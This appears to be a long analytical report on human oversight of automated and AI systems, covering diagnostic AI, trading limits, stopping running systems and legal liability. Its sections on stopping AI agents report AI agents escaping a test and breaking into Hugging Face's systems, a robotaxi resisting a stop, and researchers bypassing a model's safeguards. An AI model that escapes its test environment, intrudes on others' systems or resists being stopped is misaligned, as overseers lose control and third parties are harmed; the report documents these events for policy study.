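
*Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff et al., 2025) tested 20 clinicians on 302 difficult published cases. An AI system working alone included the correct diagnosis in its list of ten in 59 per cent of cases. Clinicians' lists included it in 52 per cent of cases when they used the system, and in 44 per cent when they used search engines and other standard resources. The AI improved the clinicians' lists, but they would have included the correct diagnosis more often if they had copied the AI's list.

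Goh and colleagues (2024) found an even larger gap in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They randomly assigned 50 American doctors to work with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The doctors with it had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Part of the gap may be because the researchers wrote careful instructions for the model, while the doctors had no special training in using it.

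An earlier meta-analysis, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), suggests that this pattern is common. It combined 106 experiments from medicine and other fields, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. AI has improved greatly since those experiments, so cases where the AI is better have probably become more common.

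On some tests, AI working alone is now right much more often than doctors working alone. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which the company's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 per cent of the time and physicians with reference materials 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

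Simulated cases are good for comparing diagnostic reasoning because everybody faces the same patient and the researchers know the correct answer. In this study, the participants also had to decide what to find out next. The emergency cases partly answer the objection that generalists would refer the hardest cases to a specialist. But simulated patients do not forget symptoms, conceal how much they drink or look much sicker than their test results suggest, as real patients sometimes do. Simulated cases also do not show whether a correct diagnosis leads to better treatment, or how many patients a wrong one would harm before somebody noticed.

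Whether a doctor should be able to overrule an AI depends on which cases the doctor overrules, as well as on which of them is more accurate on average. Suppose the AI is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and the doctor replaces its answer in 100. If the doctor picks those cases at random, about 80 of the replaced answers were correct, and the patients are worse off. If the doctor mostly picks cases where an examination reveals something the AI did not know, the overrides may correct 60 errors and introduce 20. A hospital therefore needs to record the outcomes of cases where the doctor and the AI disagree. It could also require a second doctor's opinion before anyone rejects the AI's answer, which would preserve human judgement while making careless overrides less likely.

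### When a fixed limit is safer

The choice between a hard block and a warning can be stated as a simple test. Let q be the share of attempts to exceed the limit that ought to go ahead, and s the share of harmful attempts that people abandon after a warning. Let A be the harm when a bad attempt goes ahead, and B the harm when the block stops a good one. If people who receive only a warning go ahead with all the good attempts, the hard block is safer when

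(1 − q) × (1 − s) × A > q × B

For example, suppose a warning stops half of the unjustified attempts. If 1 per cent of all attempts are justified, the block is safer unless a wrong refusal does more than about 50 times as much harm as an unjustified attempt. If 20 per cent are justified, the warning is safer once a wrong refusal does more than twice as much harm.

Citigroup's order is an easy case. The desk had no legitimate reason to sell $444 billion of shares, the warnings had no effect, and a mistaken refusal would have done little harm. The drug interaction is harder because some patients needed the treatment and a delay could harm them. For Airbus and Boeing, both kinds of mistake could destroy an aircraft, and nobody knows q well enough to say which design is safer. An additional reason to give TCAS priority is that if one crew departs from its instruction, it can become dangerous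 for the other crew to obey.

The test works only where somebody can define the limit in advance. A hospital could fix a maximum dose, but it could not specify in advance which diagnoses are reasonable. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14 of the EU AI Act seem to allow some fixed limits on the overseer's power to override, but the article contains no test for when such limits would be justified.

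### Limits fed by bad data

A fixed limit that works from false information also stops good actions, which raises q in the test. On the 737 MAX, one faulty sensor could make the software push the nose down. Using more sensors reduces the danger but does not remove it. In November 2014, two of the three sensors that measure the angle of the oncoming air froze in place on a Lufthansa A321 climbing out of Bilbao. The computers disregarded the third, which was working, and lowered the nose to prevent a stall that was not happening. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent. They regained normal control by switching off part of the system that supplied the data, which also removed the protection.

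Designers therefore have to decide in advance what a limit does when its data are missing or contradictory. In trading, the safe choice is usually to refuse the order. Citigroup's trading system rejected seven orders on arrival, some of them because it lacked data. The warning about the size of the whole basket also lacked data, but the trader could click past it.

An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of refusing an order. When the airspeed readings on Air France flight 447 became unreliable, the computers turned off the protection that normally prevents an Airbus from stalling. Turning it off avoided a false intervention like the one over Spain, but left the pilots without the protection just as they had to fly by hand. Pilots who normally fly with this kind of protection also need to practise without it.

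## Whether a running system can be stopped in time and safely

A hard limit blocks an action before it happens. Once a system is doing harm, someone has to stop it. It then matters whether they can, who is allowed to, what evidence they need, and what happens after it stops.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012 the firm began installing new code on the eight servers that ran this program. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.

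The eighth server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The firm had reused the old code's activation setting for its new code. The old code had originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but Knight had accidentally disabled that check in 2005.

When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

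Knight could have found the fault before trading began. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the program and described an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not review them.

Senior staff saw a large position building as soon as the market opened. Their monitoring software did not display the account's limit, gave no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held shares from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the shares had come from. Technology staff looked for the fault while the program kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers as well.

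Removing the newest change was dangerous while Knight's system was still connected to the market, although it is a sensible first thing to try when software fails. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Nothing in its order suggests that disconnecting was technically impossible. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

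### What an earlier stop would have saved

The loss averages about $10.2 million a minute over 45 minutes. This is a simplification, because Knight lost the money on the positions it had built up, and their cost depended on share prices that its own trades had helped to move. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

A firm that pushes up a price as it buys pays more for each further share, so the later minutes probably cost more than the early ones. The failed repair would also have made the later minutes more costly, because it added servers. The table therefore also shows what an earlier stop would have saved if the loss had grown with the square of the elapsed time.

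| Trading stops after | Loss at an even rate | Saved | Loss growing with the square of time | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $450 million | $0.2 million | $460 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million | $6 million | $454 million |
| 15 minutes | $153 million | $307 million | $51 million | $409 million |
| 30 minutes | $307 million | $153 million | $204 million | $256 million |

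On these assumptions, a stop within five minutes would have prevented 89 to 99 per cent of the loss. Staff can realistically act that quickly if they already know to disconnect first and look for the cause later, but five minutes is very little time if they have to diagnose the fault before they dare to act.

An automatic block could have been much faster. The account where the shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to any system that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. Even if they grew at only a tenth of that rate at first, they would have passed the limit in about eight seconds.

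### A five-second pause

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, a computer triggered the halt in trading. The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that a fund manager's algorithm sold about 35,000 of these contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. Buyers became scarce. SIFMA (2020), an association of US securities firms, says the contract's price fell about 5 per cent in under five minutes.

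At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Stop-loss orders sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level, so a falling price can set off one after another. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), by staff of the US futures and securities regulators, explains that the software pauses trading when such a chain would push the price outside a set range, which gives buyers time to place orders. When trading resumed, the price rose by almost 4 per cent within three minutes, according to figures that Duffy (2010) gave the Senate on behalf of the exchange's owner, CME Group.

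CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the recovery of the whole market, but it has an interest in praising its own system. The timing supports the claim for the E-mini, although buyers might have returned without a pause. The pause did not stop the fund manager's algorithm, which kept selling until 2:51 while prices rose. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of an advisory committee thought that the pause had worked well but that five seconds could be too short if major news were moving the market.

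At Knight, staff had to decide during the emergency whether the evidence justified a stop. The futures exchange had decided in advance what would justify a stop, how long it would last and how trading would resume. Such rules are easier to set for an exchange, which can measure a falling price directly, than for a firm that sees unexplained shares in an account.

The pause also covered only one market. Some firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares had their trading systems pause automatically after the sharp price moves. While the E-mini recovered, some shares briefly traded at one cent. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in certain shares while other exchanges continued as normal. Some observers thought this made matters worse by sending orders to places with even fewer buyers, and others thought it attracted buyers. The regulators' staff left the question open in their preliminary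 report.

### When stopping does harm

Each firm that paused its trading that afternoon was protecting itself, but together they left the market with too few buyers. Stopping a system can therefore harm others who depend on it.

Stopping a system can also leave the original problem unsolved. If Knight had cancelled every order after five minutes, it would still have held roughly $740 million in unwanted positions, assuming they built up at the average rate. It would have had to trade out of them at whatever prices the market offered.

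On Air France flight 447, the emergency began when the autopilot disconnected. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so a pilot or an automated system has to land it before it is safe. Emergency autoland can do this in some small aircraft, but it needs working controls, a suitable runway and enough fuel.

Switching off diagnostic software is usually less dangerous, because a clinician can read the scan without it, provided the hospital still has enough clinicians. In the Swedish screening trial, AI reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent. A hospital that had cut its staff to match would have almost 80 per cent more reading to do when it switched the software off.

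### Safe state and orderly withdrawal

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a stopped system to be in a "safe state", but as Perez points out, the Act neither defines that state nor explains how to reach it. Stopping a program that ranks job applicants is probably safe enough, since a recruiter can rank them by hand.

Stopping an AI agent may not leave the system it was working on in a safe state. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to move 300 appointments to another clinic, and the agent cancels all the old appointments before it books the new ones. If somebody stops it after 120 new bookings, it can do no further damage, but 180 patients have no appointment. To reach a safe state, the hospital would have to finish the bookings or restore the old appointments.

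European trading law comes closer to requiring an orderly withdrawal, because a firm's shutdown duties cover the orders and positions the algorithm leaves behind. A technical standard for Article 14 could likewise require providers to specify, for each kind of task, whether a stopped system should finish, undo or freeze its work, and who takes over anything left over.

This approach is harder to apply to an agent when several companies each control only part of it. Perez identifies six places where somebody could intervene.

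| Where to intervene | Who usually controls it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | Instructions it has already given |
| The agent's access to tools | Deployer | Attempts to do the same thing with another tool |
| The server running the agent's program | Deployer or cloud operator | The program, if it starts again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The program, including actions it has already begun |
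| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Effects on other people's systems |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects on other people's systems |

None of these interventions recalls a message or reverses a payment. Cutting the power can also destroy the logs staff would need to work out what the agent did, so the order of the steps matters. In the hospital example, it would probably be best to cut the agent's access to the booking system first, then save its logs, and then shut it down.

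### How often anybody stops a harmful AI system

Perez tried to measure this with the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. He used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his categories. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each classified the other 1,400 independently. Perez resolved their disagreements by a procedure he had fixed in advance, and excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part.

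In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or 80 per cent, nothing interrupted the system. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as stopping it. Of the 241 stops, 76 were private decisions, such as a developer taking its chatbot offline. Government agencies ordered 58 and courts 41, and platforms or infrastructure providers cut off 34 systems. Only 32 were technical stops inside the system, the kind suggested by the term "kill switch".

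Perez also asked whether the system could have been stopped in the cases where it was not. In 340 cases, somebody could have stopped it but did not. In the other 632, he judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126. For systems that act on their own over several steps, technology was the more common gap, missing in 30 of 35 cases.

The 80 per cent figure is a poor guide to how often attempts to stop AI fail. The database collects reports of things that went wrong, so it is unlikely to include stops that quietly prevented harm. The finding about legal authority is also weaker than it appears. The two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 per cent of cases, and Perez applied a rule that counted deepfakes and similar content as lacking legal authority. Deepfakes are also poor examples of running systems, because the software has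 finished once it has produced the video.

The figures for autonomous systems are the most relevant to AI agents but are based on very few cases. The 30 cases that lacked the technology for a stop include 15 vehicles, 8 robots and only 6 software agents. Perez found two incidents in which a system resisted being stopped, one involving a robotaxi that drove away from a police officer. His data end in May 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test.

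His survey of legal texts supports the claim about missing authority more directly. Of 40 laws, standards and company policies written to govern AI, seven contain a binding requirement on stopping, and only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a running system. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. In Vietnam, the authorities can require a suspension after a serious incident. EU authorities can have a dangerous system withdrawn or recalled, but none has the power to use the stop function that Article 14 requires.

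The count somewhat understates the law's provision for stopping systems. Thirteen of the 40 texts are American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop. Counting them as one would make the result seven of 28. Perez also left out laws that regulate an existing activity, such as a Texas provision under which the state can suspend an automated vehicle's authorisation. It is harder to dispute his finding that none of the 40 texts settles who may allow a stopped system to resume, or on what evidence.

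### Two models withdrawn for 19 days

The US directive of 12 June 2026 raised both questions. It barred foreign nationals from two versions of Anthropic's newest model, which the company had released on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

The directive rested on export control law, which governs who may obtain a technology. If Anthropic had been able to tell foreign users from Americans, it could have kept the service running for Americans instead of cutting everyone off. The harm done by stopping a system therefore depends partly on how precisely the company can choose which users to cut off.

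The evidence was also in dispute. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. It later reported that several less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities.

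If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers little that they could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome, and the government published neither the directive nor a specific security finding. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials overreacted or knew something they did not disclose.

The models returned in stages, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. On 30 June the Department of Commerce lifted the controls, according to a company notice that Willison (2026) quotes, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and government researchers had tested it. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than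 before.

Restoring access in stages let the government begin with users it trusted. But no AI law set out in advance what Anthropic had to prove, and the company noted that the industry had no agreed way to rate how serious such a bypass is. The FAA also acted on preliminary evidence when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, but it was in a better position because it had certification rules to judge the redesigned software against before it let the aircraft return about 20 months later.

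### Agents stopped by their target

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Hugging Face had no authority over the agents but stopped their attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that Hugging Face's security team stopped the agents on its systems with the help of its own AI agents. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face still did not know which model was responsible when it disclosed the intrusion. Perez writes that OpenAI took four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents.

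Hugging Face did not need permission to act because it was defending its own systems, and an intrusion justified a response regardless of who had caused it. This kind of stop works even when the agents' owner is unaware of the problem or the agents resist. But it protects only the company that notices the attack. Hugging Face could not switch off the agents themselves, which had also used accounts on four other services.

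Afterwards OpenAI deactivated the most capable model involved, an internal prototype, and restricted researchers' access to it. It also tightened controls on its research systems, which slowed its work somewhat. Outside advisers helped with the investigation and the company's safety committee oversaw it, but OpenAI apparently set the terms for continuing such tests itself.

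## Who is responsible when a person checks the machine

Having a person check a machine's output can affect legal responsibility twice. Before any harm occurs, lawmakers decide whether the check relieves a company of other duties, such as having its software certified. After harm occurs, courts and regulators decide whether to hold the reviewer, the reviewer's employer or the machine's maker responsible. The two decisions need not match. For example, a program can be exempt from regulation because a doctor reviews its advice, and the patient may then sue the doctor.

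### Between medicine and trading

A clinician's informed and unhurried review can help exempt US decision-support software from medical device law. A European trading firm remains subject to RTS 6 even when a trader gives approval. The EU's general rules on AI and personal data fall between these two positions.

The AI Act presumes that systems for the uses listed in its Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, are high-risk. Article 6(3) makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions, which Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes in full:

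- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into set categories.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review".
- It only prepares for an assessment.

None of these conditions helps if the system profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates traits such as their reliability or performance at work.

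In the second and third conditions, the person finishes before the software starts. A program that compares a teacher's new grades with that teacher's earlier ones and flags odd results could qualify. Under the American medical exemption, the software advises first and the clinician then reviews the advice. The European order, like the safety net in the German screening study, probably protects better against automation bias. But it is of little use to an employer who wants software to avoid assessing all 500 applications by hand.

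The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the exception. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft says that human involvement alone does not keep a system out of the high-risk category, although the nature and degree of that involvement may support one of the exceptions. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* emphasizes that the exceptions are narrow. Bauer says more loosely that the draft does not exempt a system whose reviewer cannot in practice overturn the output. Neither law firm's account supports the inference that a system is exempt whenever its reviewer can overturn the output.

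Companies also cannot avoid high-risk classification by dividing a system into harmless parts. According to Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines AI systems*, the exceptions do not cover a component of a larger system, including an AI agent, if the joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A recruitment agent that sorts, summarises and scores CVs would therefore be high-risk as a whole.

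The provider classifies its own system under the supervision of national authorities. According to the Commission's draft, a clause in the terms of service is not enough to exclude high-risk uses if the provider's marketing encourages them. A customer can also become responsible. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for screening applicants may acquire the provider's duties, including the duty to design the system for effective oversight. The employer would find that design duty hard to fulfil because it did not build the model.

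### Scores that people follow

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Companies may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Companies that rely on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the result.

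In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve each result. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that it only supplied scores and its customers made the decisions.

The Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant had a poor score. The Court of Justice worried that otherwise nobody would have to give the applicant an explanation, because the agency would say it had made no decision and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

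Under the ruling, what matters is what determines the result, even if a bank employee is involved, but it is hard to measure how "strongly" a bank relies on a score. A bank that refuses 98 per cent of applicants with poor scores may follow the score blindly, or may check each case and usually agree. The same score could also count as a decision at one bank but not at another, and the agency that produces the score may not know how either bank uses it.

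| Rule | Effect of a human check | What matters about the check |
|---|---|---|
| US device law | Can help to exempt decision-support software | Whether the clinician can independently review the basis of the advice |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Does not exempt a system by itself, but may support an exception | What the person does, and how far the system influences the decision |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Can take a decision outside the article | Whether the person draws strongly on the machine's output |
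| RTS 6 | Does not exempt a firm if an algorithm set any parameter of the order | Nothing |

### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

Suppose a lender makes 20,000 automated decisions a year, and the law would exempt it from duties costing €100,000 a year if a person reviewed each decision. A careful review takes ten minutes, so at €40 an hour, careful reviews cost about €133,000 a year. Having an employee glance at each case for ten seconds costs about €2,200. If either kind of review qualifies for the exemption, the lender saves almost €98,000 by using quick glances but loses about €33,000 by using careful reviews.

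An exemption for any human involvement therefore mostly rewards the kind of review that protects nobody. ESMA's approach removes this incentive.

There is still a good case for exempting systems that receive real human review. If a lender faces the same duties with or without a reviewer, the law gives it no reason to spend €133,000 on a careful one. Some duties may also be redundant when a competent person examines every case with independent information. A small developer may be unable to afford those duties, and a hospital would then lose a useful program whose mistakes its doctors could easily have caught.

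Lawmakers could make the exemption depend on evidence, such as a minimum time per case and a catch rate measured with planted errors. The company would have to supply that evidence and lose the exemption if the results worsened. This would cost more to supervise than ESMA's rule, so it makes most sense where compliance is expensive and somebody can establish what the right answer was. Lawmakers could also relax only the duties that the review replaces. A careful reviewer may make some of the software's explanations unnecessary, but an injured person would still need records to find out what happened.

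### After an air accident

When passengers die on an international flight, their families usually do not have to prove whether the pilot or the autopilot was at fault. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, the airline owes them proven damages up to roughly $200,000 per passenger regardless of fault. Above that amount, it can avoid liability only by proving that neither it nor its staff were negligent, or that somebody else's negligence alone caused the damage. The airline can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

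Pilots can still lose their licences. Speciale and Venhuizen describe how the NTSB narrowed the defence of reasonable reliance in 1992. A captain may now rely on somebody else's work only if three things are true:

- The task was the other person's responsibility.
- The captain had no independent duty or ability to check the information.
- The captain had no reason to doubt the other person's performance.

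The board has rejected the defence where a captain assumed the co-pilot would enter an altitude correctly. Safety experts told Speciale and Venhuizen that such strictness could undermine cockpit teamwork, because captains who answer for everything have less reason to delegate. The cases concern reliance on people, but a similar test for machines would give little protection to a pilot who could have compared two displays, and more to one misled by a hidden software fault.

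Pilots are responsible for checking that an aircraft is fit to fly, and the usual standard is whether they knew or should have known of a defect. In one case, a cargo pilot reported the faults an inspector had found, waited for the repair, looked over the aircraft and flew, but the repair shop had not finished the work. The NTSB accepted that the pilot had reasonably relied on his employer's assurances, but suspended his licence for ten days instead of the sixty the FAA wanted.

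### The Air France 447 trial

The criminal case over Air France flight 447 concerned whether Airbus, which built the aircraft, and Air France, which trained the crew, were responsible despite the pilots' mistakes. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but an appeal court sent both companies to trial for involuntary manslaughter.

In April 2023 the trial court acquitted Air France and Airbus over the Rio-Paris crash. According to Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023), the judge listed four acts of negligence by Airbus and one by Air France, but found only a probable causal link to the crash, which was not enough for a conviction. Both companies remained responsible in civil law. The prosecutors had also concluded that the evidence did not establish guilt, but their superiors appealed the acquittal.

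The Paris appeal court convicted both companies on 21 May 2026, and its *Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026) lists the faults it found. Airbus had not provided a message in the first seconds explaining the source of the failure, and it had not introduced a suitable stall recovery procedure before the accident. It had been slow to tell airlines what it knew about ice blocking the speed sensors. It had also kept the failure rated "major", when a "dangerous" rating would have allowed the authorities to ground the aircraft. Boeing later rated an unwanted activation of MCAS "major" too.

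Air France had not trained its pilots adequately for such a failure. Its crews had reported similar incidents in 2008 and 2009, but the airline did not turn their reports into useful information for other pilots.

The appeal court found that each fault had contributed to the deaths in an indirect but certain way. It rejected the defence's argument that the pilots' errors alone had caused the accident. A company that does not give pilots the information or training they need therefore cannot use their failure to cope as a complete defence. Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* quotes the court as calling the companies "solely and entirely responsible". That goes further than the published list, which rejects the claim that only the pilots were at fault but does not show that they made no mistakes.

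The Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) fined each company €225,000, the legal maximum. Together the fines come to less than €2,000 for each person who died, so any deterrent effect has to come from civil claims and damage to the companies' reputations. But Hochman (2016) thought in *Failsafe?* that the industry had little motivation to fix its problems with automation, even under the threat of catastrophic litigation.

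The convictions may not be final. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that both companies intended to appeal to the Court of Cassation, which reviews questions of law. Airbus points out in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the ruling contradicts both the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. Judges who studied the same accident disagreed about causation, which suggests that causation will be difficult to prove for AI systems that leave poorer records than an airliner's flight recorders.

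A second conviction followed in September 2026. Dominican Republic Post's *Paris court finds Swiftair guilty over 2014 Mali crash that killed 116* (2026) reports that negligent training for icy conditions played a role in the crash of an airliner that the Spanish company Swiftair operated for Air Algérie. The crew had not switched on an anti-icing system. They had also missed required refresher flights, and the captain had not completed an adequate proficiency check. Swiftair, which had ten days to appeal, maintained that it had followed the safety rules.

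### Doctors who follow or reject the software

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence must generally prove that the doctor fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful doctor would have done, and that this caused the harm. Neither following software nor rejecting it is an automatic defence. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) concluded in *JAMA* that the safest course for American doctors was to use AI to confirm the usual treatment. A doctor who follows unusual advice that turns out to be wrong risks liability, but one who gives standard care instead usually does not, even if the advice was right. This rule protects patients from bad software, but it also means they lose some of the benefit of software that is better than current practice.

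Few courts have decided such cases, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave about 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a story in which an AI system recommended a standard or an unusual drug dose, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants judged doctors more favourably both for giving standard care and for following the AI. A doctor advised to give standard care could therefore reduce the risk of liability by accepting the advice, but rejecting unusual advice to give standard care brought no similar protection.

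A 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*, tested how people judge radiologists who miss a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 73 per cent of participants sided with the patient if AI had detected the problem, compared with 50 per cent if the AI had missed it too. In the cancer case the figures were about 79 and 64 per cent. Compared with a case without AI, participants blamed the radiologist more when the AI had found the problem, but not significantly less when the AI had also missed it.

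These experiments give only rough guidance on real trials. The participants read short descriptions and did not hear expert witnesses or discuss the case with other jurors, and most real claims end before a jury decides. But doctors may respond to the risk of a lawsuit anyway. In the German screening study, radiologists rejected most of the software's alerts. If each rejection could become evidence against them, some radiologists would probably recall more healthy women to protect themselves. Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to leave overseers free to disregard an output, but doctors who fear a lawsuit are less free to do so.

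Hospitals can reduce this pressure by recording how often the software raises false alarms, so that a court can judge a doctor's decision to reject an alert in context. Hospitals also often share responsibility, as employers or because they chose and maintained the software. A doctor who has fifteen seconds for each alert can more plausibly blame the hospital if its managers set the pace.

### When the maker has warned the doctor

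In most US states, the maker of a prescription drug or device fulfils its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor. The doctor is a "learned intermediary" who decides on the treatment and informs the patient. This rule makes sense when the doctor can act on the warning. For example, if a drug is dangerous for people with kidney disease, the doctor can test the patient's kidneys before prescribing it.

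A warning about diagnostic AI is often less useful. If the maker states that its program misses one cancer in ten, the radiologist still does not know which scans to distrust. Such a warning may protect the maker in court more than it protects the patient. But the doctrine does not excuse an inadequate warning, and patients may still be able to claim that the design was defective, although some American courts have hesitated to treat software as a product.

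When a device gives its result alone, there may be no doctor to act as an intermediary. The company behind IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease, has accepted responsibility for the system's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. Doctronic also obtained malpractice insurance for its AI that renews prescriptions in Utah. A maker that pays for errors has a direct reason to prevent them, but a law requiring it to pay protects patients better than a company's promise does.

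### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive places more of the risk on manufacturers. It expressly covers software, including AI, and will apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. Bauer notes that courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect or a causal link in some cases. One such case is when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, though the injured person must still show that the defect or the link is likely.

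The provision most important to human oversight covers harm that a third party helped cause. If a defective program and a doctor's mistake together harm a patient, the doctor's part does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. The manufacturer may be able to recover some of this money from the doctor or hospital under national law, but the patient does not have to wait for them to settle their shares. A company therefore gains much less from placing a person between its software and the patient.

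Courts can also presume a defect if a product violates mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once Article 14 applies to medical AI, a manufacturer whose design prevented effective oversight might face this presumption. Injured people could then rely on the article in compensation cases, although the AI Act itself gives them no right to damages.

The directive covers death, injury, some property damage and the loss of data, but not a lost job or loan. A rejected applicant would have to rely on discrimination law or on the GDPR, which allows compensation for violations of Article 22. The Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive to make evidence easier to obtain in negligence cases, but withdrew it from its work programme in February 2025. Bauer finds no successor under discussion. Many of the AI Act's high-risk uses therefore fall outside the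 rules that would help an injured patient most.

### Trading firms and their suppliers

Financial regulators have less trouble deciding whom to pursue. Under RTS 6, a firm must answer to the regulator for a faulty algorithm even if it can sue the supplier for breach of contract. British regulators fined Citigroup after one of its traders mistyped an order, and the SEC penalised Knight Capital rather than the technician who missed a server.

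Trading firms also bear much of the damage themselves. Knight's loss was about 38 times its penalty, so the firm already had a strong financial reason to prevent such errors. An employer that wrongly rejects a good applicant, however, may never notice a loss. A law that makes the employer responsible would therefore need effective fines or compensation, because the employer's own losses will not give it the same reason to prevent errors.

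Contracts might impose part of this discipline before the AI Act's high-risk duties begin. Bauer suggests that a provider could promise its client a large payment if a failure slips past the human reviewers, which would show that the provider expects to keep them competent. But English courts, for example, refuse to enforce a payment out of all proportion to the client's legitimate interest, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted preserving human skill as such an interest. Such a contract would also protect the client before anyone else.

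### Whether blame falls on people without control

Elish's claim about moral crumple zones, in which an operator with little control takes the blame, fits public reactions in these fields better than the final legal outcomes. News reports on flight 447 concentrated on the pilots, who had died and could not defend themselves, and a court convicted the companies only after almost 17 years. In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the French pilots' union SNPL welcomed the ruling as an essential step in recognising who was responsible.

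The case of the Überlingen collision followed a similar course, with a worse result. In February 2004, before investigators published their final report, a man whose wife and children had died in the collision killed the controller who had been on duty that night. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four other employees of the air traffic control company, three of them managers. A court can therefore assign responsibility correctly but too late to help the person who was blamed first.

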